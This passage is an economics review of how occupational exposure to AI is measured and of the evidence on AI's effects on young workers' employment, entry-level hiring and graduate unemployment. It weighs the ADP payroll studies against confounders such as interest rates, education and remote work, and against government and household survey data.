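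Measures of different things can diverge further. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) presents an index of how far AI can assist workers and compares it with others across 207 occupations. The index has a correlation of 0.85 with the version of Eloundou and colleagues' score that gives E2 tasks full credit, but only 0.21 with the version that gives them no credit. Brookings notes that clerical jobs often rank high on what AI could do but low on current use.

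Counts of conversations don't match workers' own reports well either. According to work by Alexander Bick and co-authors that Yin and Ogut cite, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are matched to the task "Edit written materials or documents". But only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task, so a nurse who asks a chatbot to polish a letter may add to the measured exposure of editors.

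Changing the measure of AI exposure can change a finding. Yin and Ogut used census data to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after 2022. They kept the people, years and method the same and changed only the source of the conversation counts. With the first release of Claude.ai data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower. With the February 2026 release, it was 0.22 points lower, although the employment data ended in 2024 in both cases. With business API traffic, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence of a reversal.

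Adjusting the scores to match the occupational mix of the workforce shrank the estimated effect by 93% for a measure based on Claude and by 42% for one based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce. The most exposed occupations changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

This correction may go too far. Programmers are over-represented among Claude's users partly because AI is especially useful for their work, so dividing by their over-representation removes some of the exposure the data are meant to measure. If a score is only an occupation's share of conversations, the correction reduces it to the occupation's size. Mouchel and colleagues instead adjusted their scores towards observed use, and exposure moved towards better-paid occupations. Both corrections are defensible,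 but retraining money would go to different people depending on which one was used.

Other findings depend less on the choice of exposure measure. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) repeated its analysis with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that, under alternative measures, employment of young workers diverges between more and less exposed occupations. Both studies compare broad groups of occupations, which requires only a roughly correct ranking. A headline figure for how many workers are exposed deserves much less trust because it depends on the level of the scores.

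But agreement between measures doesn't prove that AI is the cause. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that measures built on O\*NET may agree partly because they share a source. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, a single dimension, roughly how much thinking work an occupation involves, accounts for 62% of the variation across eleven indices. So anything else that affected office jobs after 2022 could produce similar results with most of these indices.

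### From exposure to job loss

The argument that workers in an exposed occupation will lose their jobs has five premises.

1. AI can do many of the occupation's tasks well enough.
2. Employers adopt it for those tasks.
3. It costs less than the labour it saves.
4. Demand for the output doesn't grow enough to keep everyone busy.
5. The remaining tasks don't give employers a reason to keep the same workers.

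Exposure scores are mainly evidence of which tasks AI can do, and weak evidence even of that, because a task can get the highest score when AI halves the time it takes and a person does the rest. Benchmarks test more directly whether AI can do a task, but they cover a narrower set of tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the usual objection about adoption, that organisations change slowly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often required firms to reorganise jobs and workplaces. But the same companies described reduced hiring, though few layoffs. Firms that have adopted AI may therefore need fewer new workers well before the average firm has caught up.

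Cost is also an obstacle, though a less obvious one because chatbots are cheap. More valuable work tends to need more computing. Marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors earn $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens. The token counts are relative, so they don't show whether computing costs 1% or 50% of the wage it might replace. Employers also have to pay people to check the results.

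Suppose AI cuts the hours needed for each rental by 30%. An agency then needs the same staff only if it handles 43% more rentals. If wages are half of its costs and it passes on the whole saving, its fee falls by 15%, and that price cut would have to raise demand by 43%. This seems unlikely for rentals, because a lower fee doesn't create more flats. It is more plausible for software, where many potential customers can't afford what they want.

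David Autor and Neil Thompson emphasise that the effect of the remaining tasks depends on how much skill they require. If AI takes over the routine parts of a job, the rest may need more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job, and pay may fall even if employment doesn't.

Anthropic's workforce is an early example of the first outcome. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and managers put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy. Few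 employers use AI so heavily, though, and a smaller junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 33% chance. The argument is therefore unreliable for any one occupation, but it would be surprising if none of the hundreds of exposed occupations met all five conditions.

### Repeated data on tasks

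Most employment studies treat exposure as fixed, and some still use ratings from early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that researchers can update it and compare two versions task by task. If a newer model does the rating, though, a higher score may mean that AI has improved or that the new model gives higher ratings to the same capabilities. Using the same rater for both old and new AI systems would help separate these explanations.

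New ratings still wouldn't capture changes in how workers spend their time. Suppose a rental agent spends 20% of her hours writing listings and uses AI only for help, so the task contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to her observed exposure. Two years later, her AI use for the task is fully automated and the task takes 10% of her hours, so it still contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. With midpoint weights, the within-group change is +0.075 and the composition effect is −0.075, so her score stays the same although AI does much more of her work. If she stopped spending time on listings, her score would fall. Keeping the weights at their pre-AI levels avoids this and raises the task's contribution from 0.10 to 0.20.

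To make that calculation, researchers need to know how long people, including those who don't use AI, spend on each task. Yin and Ogut point out that no representative source links working time to O\*NET's tasks. Existing surveys ask workers whether they use AI, but usually include too few people to give reliable figures for a single occupation. With records of tasks, hours and AI use from the same firms over several years, researchers could find out whether a rental agency that saves hours with AI handles more rentals, spends more time on other tasks or employs fewer people.

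## Entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's payroll records to follow the same American firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure score and workers into six age groups, then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

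The sample showed no widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Employment of 35- to 40-year-olds rose by 11%, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2% because a decline in exposed occupations outweighed growth in the others.

### Where the 19% comes from

The table follows 100 jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022.

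| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

The study's headline finding is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in other occupations. From a starting level of 100, their employment fell to 89 in the exposed occupations and rose to 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

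A gap of that size barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and those in exposed occupations less than 5.7%. The 11% decline in their employment reduced total employment growth by at most 0.6 percentage points. If their employment had grown by 10% instead, the total would have been at most 1.2 points higher after three and a half years, or less than 0.03 points a month.

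The 19% compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs or failed to find one. Suppose 100 young workers start out split equally between the two groups, and AI leads five of them to move from exposed to less exposed jobs. The groups now have 45 and 55 members. Exposed employment fell by only 10% and everyone has a job, but exposed employment is 18% below the other group's because each switch shrinks one group and enlarges the other. Some switching of this kind probably happened, but it can't explain why total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell while every older group's grew.

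### Fewer hires or more departures

Employment in a group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker who had not been on a firm's payroll the month before appeared on it, and a separation when a worker disappeared from it. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in the top fifth of occupations by exposure than in the bottom fifth, so a wave of dismissals can't explain the employment gap between them. Hiring rates for the two groups diverged after 2022.

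Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed found the same in the household survey. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* reports that the share of young workers in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Young people in these occupations did not become more likely to move from a job into unemployment. The share fell mainly because people outside the labour force, such as students, went straight into exposed jobs less often. Even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

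Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that a slowdown in hiring at all ages can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

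Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that rarely require a degree. Exposed jobs usually require more education, so people enter them later, and the 22–25 group in these jobs depends unusually heavily on new hires. This difference from other jobs is much smaller in the two groups they cite, so finding the gap there weakens the ageing explanation but does not eliminate it.

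If firms cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by a fifth and kept it at that level, the 22–25 group would be 15% smaller after three years and 20% smaller after four. The shortfall would then spread to people in their late twenties. An analyst could wrongly conclude that AI had begun to replace more experienced workers, when the people missing at 27 were those whom firms had not hired at 22.

Hiring rates can mislead in the opposite direction. Using government payroll records, Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that hires of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped sharply in the most exposed industries after ChatGPT's release, but that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. The rate recovered because its denominator, the number of young employees, had shrunk. If a firm has 100 young employees and 40% of its young employees leave each year, it must hire 40 a year to keep that number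 steady. If it hires only 32 a year, its young workforce eventually settles at 80. Its hiring rate is then 32/80, or 40% again, although it hires a fifth fewer people than before.

Even the split between hiring and separations depends on definitions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) analyse the same government records as Tucker. When they count every hire, hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net loss and separations for the rest. When they count only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter, hiring accounts for more than three fifths. A student who works at a bank for six weeks can count as both a hire and a separation under the first definition and as neither under the second. The first estimate is also very imprecise. The records are therefore stronger evidence that employment fell than they are for any exact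 split between hiring and separations.

### Automated use, pay and gender

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested which kind of AI use goes with the decline by including each occupation's automated, assisted and total use, taken from the Anthropic Economic Index, in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automated use. The gap was under four points at ages 26 to 30 and less than one point from age 41. Assisted use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with growth about two points higher at ages 41 to 49.

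They call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI affects employment. With newer Claude data, the result for automated use holds up, but the pattern for assisted use becomes mixed. One reason for caution is that the occupations with the lowest shares of assisted use hardly appear in Claude's traffic, so comparing them with those with the highest shares is partly a comparison between non-users and users. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

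A possible mechanism is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and textbooks, and complements tacit knowledge, which they learn on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on each. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this relationship is not statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this relationship remains significant with the same control. The Dallas Fed also finds rising wages in exposed occupations that value tacit knowledge and experience.

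Base pay has changed little. Hiring fewer beginners would by itself raise average pay, so the Stanford researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at young hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. Both results exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so they would not reflect any cuts to those forms of pay.

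Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's. This gap could arise even if AI affected men and women in the same occupation identically. Suppose 70% of young women and 45% of young men work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If employment falls by 11% there and grows by 10% elsewhere for both sexes, women's total employment falls by 4.7% and men's rises by 0.6%. The difference between the sexes is a composition effect, but women still lose jobs. Men and women also hold different occupations within each fifth, with men in the most exposed fifth more often doing technical work such as software development. ADP's sample overrepresents exposed occupations, especially for women, so it may overstate the national decline in women's employment.

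### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, responded that interest rates explain the decline better than AI does.

1. Job adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.
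2. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to other companies' software only in March, and its business version came out in August.
3. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, which the critics consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. The figure for the least exposed fifth is under 2%.
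4. Adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. By the ageing arithmetic, that would be enough to shrink the youngest group.

The timing of the decline makes it hard to attribute all of it to AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) suggests that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. That could explain a drop in early 2023, but not one that began before ChatGPT existed. The explanation is also hard to test, because a firm that hires less in anticipation of AI looks the same as one that hires less because money is tight.

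The critics' explanation fits later events less well. Interest rates peaked and then fell, yet the gap kept widening into 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changes, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Occupations such as construction are sensitive to interest rates but barely exposed to AI.

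Both sides cite the same research on interest rates by Gregor Zens and two co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers who do easily automated tasks hardest. The Stanford researchers used its estimates for each occupation and found that occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average. These findings are compatible if the tasks that older technology could automate differ from those exposed to chatbots. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) acknowledges that the estimates use broad occupational groups and don't separate young workers from others. The estimates also predate 2020, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

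In a separate check using her records, Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but not the sudden drop in hires at the end of 2022.

The end of the pandemic boom can explain only part of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and relative employment was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The remaining 17 points need another explanation, such as AI, remote work or the pandemic's damage to education.

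### Education and remote work

Controlling for education changes the results most. The table gives the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25. One column uses firms present in the data since 2018 and the other, firms present since 2021.

| Held fixed | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
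| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote work | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Holding an occupation's share of graduates fixed halves the gap in the researchers' preferred sample, from a coefficient of −0.179 to −0.091, and removes more than two thirds of it in the other sample. Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. If something else hurt young graduates, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, education is a confounder and the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. If AI mainly replaces knowledge learned in formal education, then education is part of how AI affects hiring, and holding it fixed hides some of the effect.

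The graduate shares come from 2017, so AI can't have changed them, and they aren't a mediator in Pearl's strict sense. They may instead be a second measure of exposure. A crude exposure score and the graduate shares could each capture part of what AI can do, and holding one fixed would then understate the effect of the other.

AI exposure and the share of graduates in an occupation are too closely correlated for the data to separate their effects. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare. The 95% interval around −9.1 runs from roughly −19.5 to +1.3, so it includes both the original gap and no gap. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, and this split extends to workers up to age 30. A shock that affected only graduates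 would not produce that pattern. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, and cites this as a sign that AI is not the main cause of the weak labour market.

Jobs exposed to AI also tend to be suited to remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced staff. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and suitability for remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same regression, the association with AI exposure mostly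 disappeared.

By contrast, in the Stanford team's replication on ADP data, AI exposure lowered the junior share in 2025 by 1.1 points per standard deviation when considered alone, and by 1.5 points when remote work was included, which itself had a small positive effect. AI exposure and remote work rank occupations similarly (a correlation of 0.77), so the result depends on the minority of occupations where they differ, and small differences between datasets can change which one appears responsible. The studies also define juniors differently, with Lambert and Schindler using the position and the worker's history and the Stanford team using age.

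Lambert and Schindler also have evidence that doesn't rely on scores. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms did. This fits their explanation, but other research finds that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. Some of the apparent effect of remote work may therefore be due to AI.

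### Surviving firms and national surveys

The Stanford sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and such firms tend to grow. Their employment rose by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls. The researchers got similar results when they included firms that joined or left ADP, but that check still leaves out firms that never used ADP. The sample also has few firms with under ten employees. If start-ups hired the young programmers whom large firms turned away, ADP's data would show only the jobs lost.

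The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, includes workers at start-ups. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers, and chance could explain a gap of that size. The ADP gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The table breaks the comparison down by sector, using full-time employees in the survey.

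| Sector | Share of jobs, survey | Share of jobs, ADP | Gap, survey | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information, finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport, utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health, public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

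The mix of sectors accounts for little of the difference between ADP and the survey, even though ADP has far more professional and financial jobs, where the gap is widest. The average of ADP's sector gaps is about −12.6 points when weighted by ADP's own mix and about −10.9 when weighted by the survey's. Most of the disagreement is within sectors, above all in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than others.

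Part of that result comes from the survey's weights. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates between the two years, which affects employment totals just as the new population controls affected participation. Without weights, the gap in education, health and public administration falls from +24.5 to +11.2 points, and the overall gap roughly doubles, to between 4 and 5 points, which is still much smaller than ADP's. The agreement in professional, information and financial services is reassuring for those sectors, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

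### Comparisons within firms

The study's best-known figure, the employment shortfall for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%. Four of those six points are a real widening, and two come from a change of measure. The 13% and 16% came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm. In August 2026 the researchers switched to a simple comparison with less exposed occupations. On that measure, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a shortfall of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

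The new measure requires choosing the age group and the exposure cut-offs, despite their claim that it requires no modelling choices, but it is easier to check than the old one. The old measure has also become less reliable. The old measure compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month, so a general slump at a firm can't create a gap between them. The estimates below, converted from log points, give the relative change for workers aged 22 to 25.

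| Version and sample | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, strict size filter | −11.0% | −10.0% |
| June 2026 data, same filter | −5.2% | −12.0% |
| June 2026 data, light filter | −6.6% | −10.7% |

The −5.2% estimate is no longer statistically significant. The researchers had improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and had filled in missing occupations from workers' other records, and these changes affected the firm-level results more than the raw figures. All the estimates are still negative, but for the most exposed fifth they are less than half the size of the raw gap. Much of that gap may therefore come from differences between firms. If rising interest rates hurt firms with many exposed workers, the firm is a confounder and the smaller estimates are better. But if adopting AI led some firms to hire fewer young people in every occupation,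 comparing workers within those firms would miss that effect.

ADP's data don't show which firms adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger of Harvard tried to identify them using online profiles and job adverts for about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job whose purpose was to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but employed 16% of the workers.

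From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The decline came mainly from slower hiring, and juniors at adopters became less likely to leave. Within adopting firms, tasks that AI can do also became less common in adverts for junior jobs. This is stronger evidence that AI caused the decline than a comparison of occupations would be, because it holds industry trends fixed and compares juniors with seniors at the same firm.

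The study is observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the 9%. A firm that has decided to reorganise around fewer, more experienced staff may advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan. Many firms also use AI without advertising such a job, which puts them in the comparison group and probably makes the estimate too small. Young people whom adopters turned away may also have found work at other firms, raising junior employment there, so the 9% can't be read as a national loss.

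### Government records and earlier recessions

Tucker used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from employers' records. They cover far more firms than ADP's data but record industry instead of occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as working in an exposed industry. She found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed industries. Most sectors showed the same relationship. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

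Meng and Chen asked whether similar gaps had opened before AI could have caused them. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 and applied the same exposure ranking to two earlier recessions and their aftermaths. The figures are employment changes in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

| | 2001 episode | 2008–09 episode | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
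| Younger, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Gap specific to younger workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row is the difference between exposed and other industries for younger workers minus the same difference for older workers. For 2023–25 that is (−14.3 − 8.2) − (2.3 − 6.9), or about −17.8. Recessions produced a gap of almost the same size in the other two periods, so a decline concentrated among young workers in exposed industries is not by itself a sign of AI.

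But the United States had no recession between 2023 and 2025. In three-year periods without one, the gap was usually between −8 and +8 points. Exposed industries shed older workers in both earlier episodes but not in this one. The recent pattern is therefore unusual for a growing economy. It could be due to AI, or to a hiring slump that was severe in exposed industries but did not spread to the whole economy. Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. This makes it hard to separate the effect of exposure from that of anything else that affected sectors such as finance or information.

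Their household survey results raise a question about timing. At ages 22 to 25, the gap was only about 2 points from November 2022 to June 2025, then almost 13 points from July 2025 to September 2026. The survey is too small to have reliably detected a gap of less than about 11 points in the earlier period, so the small early gap doesn't contradict the ADP figures. The later gap shrinks to 2 points, and is no longer significant, if every combination of occupation and state counts equally, whatever its size.

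In the survey, the number of young workers in exposed occupations hardly changed. The gap appeared because employment grew among young people in other occupations and among older workers in exposed ones. The 11% fall in the ADP data may therefore be specific to the firms in its sample, even if young people's employment in exposed occupations is lagging more widely.

### Studies from other countries

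In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government employment records. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary of the 2025 version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI's effects on earnings and hours were very close to zero. Employment of young workers had declined, but they compared workplaces that did and didn't adopt AI and found that AI was not the cause.

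That appears to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, who also compared adopters with other employers. One likely reason is that they measured adoption differently. The Danish surveys record ordinary use of AI tools at work, which is widespread, whereas the American measure counts only the few firms that hired someone to reorganise work around AI. Giving staff a chatbot may have little effect on hiring even if redesigning the work has a large one. The 2025 Danish results also covered only about two years after ChatGPT's release, and much of the widening in the American figures came later.

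Labour law can also produce an age gap. Meng and Chen cite Swedish research on employers that considers legal incentives to keep long-serving staff as an alternative explanation. If such rules decide who is laid off first, a firm that shrinks for any reason will lose its youngest workers, even in occupations where AI does senior workers' jobs as well as it does junior ones.

Palladino and co-authors studied permanent contracts in France and found that employers hired fewer young people in jobs highly exposed to AI but also ended fewer of their contracts. If an employer that used to hire 30 young people a year and lose 30 now hires 20 and loses 20, its headcount stays the same. The young people who already work there are more secure, but ten others each year have to look elsewhere.

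## Unemployment and underemployment among graduates

Graduates who can't find a job that matches their training may keep searching, give up, go back to university or take a job that requires less training. Only the first group counts as unemployed, so the graduate unemployment rate can stay low while graduates' prospects get worse.

Suppose that of 100 recent graduates, 55 have jobs that need a degree, 40 have other jobs and 5 are unemployed. Employers then cut five of the jobs that need a degree. The effect on the statistics depends on what the five graduates who lose those jobs do next.

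| | Unemployment rate | Employed graduates in jobs that need no degree | All graduates in degree jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0% | 42.1% | 55% |
| All five keep searching | 10.0% | 44.4% | 50% |
| All five stop searching | 5.3% | 44.4% | 50% |
| All five take other jobs | 5.0% | 47.4% | 50% |

Going back to university has the same effect on the figures as giving up the job search, unless the statistics exclude students. If they do, the last column falls only to 52.6%, because the five graduates also drop out of the total.

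### Two meanings of underemployment

The first meaning of underemployment is working fewer hours than one wants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as working part-time for economic reasons if they want full-time work and are available for it, but their employer has cut their hours or they can't find a full-time job. Commentators often use the Bureau's broadest measure of labor market slack, U-6, which adds these people to the unemployed and to those who want a job and have searched within the past year.

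The second meaning of underemployment covers graduates in jobs that don't need a degree, such as a graduate who works 40 hours a week in a shop. The first meaning concerns hours, and would cover a teacher whose school has halved hers. The two are easy to confuse, and NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026) uses the word in both senses.

The best-known figures on graduate underemployment come from the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The New York Fed classifies jobs using an O\*NET questionnaire in which workers report what education a new hire in their occupation would need. If at least half say a bachelor's degree, it counts the occupation as a college job. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates who work in other occupations.

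The measure counts every graduate in an occupation as underemployed if fewer than half of its workers say that a degree is necessary, and none otherwise, so a small change in the answers can reclassify them all. AI could cause such a change. If software made insurance underwriting easy enough for people without degrees, and the New York Fed adopted workers' new answers, measured underemployment could rise even though every underwriter still had the same job. The measure would also miss a graduate who keeps the title of analyst but now only checks a chatbot's output.

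Poleg points out in *Recent Graduate Underemployment* that underemployment in this sense doesn't imply low pay or short hours. Some graduates use such jobs to gain experience before they move on.

### Graduate unemployment since 1990

In the third quarter of 2026, unemployment among recent graduates was 5.2%, its lowest in more than a year, but underemployment rose to 42.5% (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026). The table compares these figures with the New York Fed's for the first quarter. The last column is the share of the graduate labour force with a job, multiplied by the share of those jobs that need a degree.

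| 2026 | Unemployment | Underemployment | Graduate labour force in degree jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| Third quarter | 5.2% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

Fewer graduates were unemployed, but a slightly smaller share had a job that required their degree. The decline in that share is small enough to be sampling error. Still, the fall in unemployment alone is poor evidence that graduates' prospects improved.

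Since 1990, when the series begins, a large minority of recent graduates has worked in jobs that do not require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute notes that this share has risen only slightly over the last three years and was higher in the past.

Unemployment has changed more than underemployment. From 1990 until about the end of 2018, recent graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, uses a 12-month average to date the reversal to early 2019. By June 2026 the gap was the widest on record.

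Raderman argues in a guest post for Employ America that this timing makes AI an unlikely cause. He is right about the reversal, which came almost four years before ChatGPT, but most of the rise in graduate unemployment came later. The rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, and SIEPR puts the increase over the last three of those years at 1.6 points. Overall unemployment also rose after 2022, by roughly half as much, so at most about 0.8 points need an explanation specific to recent graduates.

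### Fairlie and Wu's summer comparison

New graduates look for work mainly in summer, so a fall in entry-level hiring should be easiest to see then. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the household survey to compare June through August 2026 with the same months of the four previous years. The sample is people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer studying.

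In earlier years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the other months. The rate for bachelor's graduates of all ages also rises in summer, but by less. Before seasonal adjustment, it went from 3.0% in May 2026 to 3.7% in July, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026). Anyone who compared July with the preceding spring could mistake this seasonal rise for an effect of AI.

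TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* gives the summer unemployment rate for recent graduates as 6.3% in 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026. This rate is higher than the New York Fed's partly because it covers a younger group, in which new graduates make up a larger share. If 12% of graduates in their first year after university are unemployed and 4% of the others are, the overall rate is 6.0% when first-year graduates are a quarter of the group and 5.3% when they are a sixth.

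Fairlie and Wu then widened the definition of unemployment to include the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who say they want a job but haven't searched for one in the past four weeks. Some of these graduates are moving house or have yet to start searching. Including them raises the rate by nearly two points, but the wider rate did not increase significantly in summer 2026 either.

They also used two comparison groups, graduates aged 30 to 49 and people aged 22 to 25 without degrees. For each, they calculated

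relative change = (recent graduates in 2026 − recent graduates before) − (comparison group in 2026 − comparison group before)

Comparing young graduates with older graduates helps to control for anything that affects all graduates, and comparing them with young non-graduates helps to control for anything that affects all young people. Neither comparison showed a significant rise. This counts against the most alarming forecasts. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years, but the rate was lower than in 2024.

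A smaller effect, of up to roughly 1.5 percentage points, could have escaped notice. This estimate starts from the Bureau's threshold for the national unemployment rate, 0.21 points in a month. If about four million people in the labour force fit Fairlie and Wu's definition and 7.3% of them are unemployed, the equivalent threshold for that group is about 1.8 points in a month. Averaging over three months and comparing with the average of four earlier summers lowers it to about 1.5 points, or 60,000 people. The comparison with young non-graduates is even less precise, because it adds their sampling error.

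In the first table, employers closed 9% of the degree jobs. If one of the five people affected kept searching and the other four took jobs that needed no degree, unemployment would rise by only one percentage point. Fairlie and Wu would probably have found no significant change.

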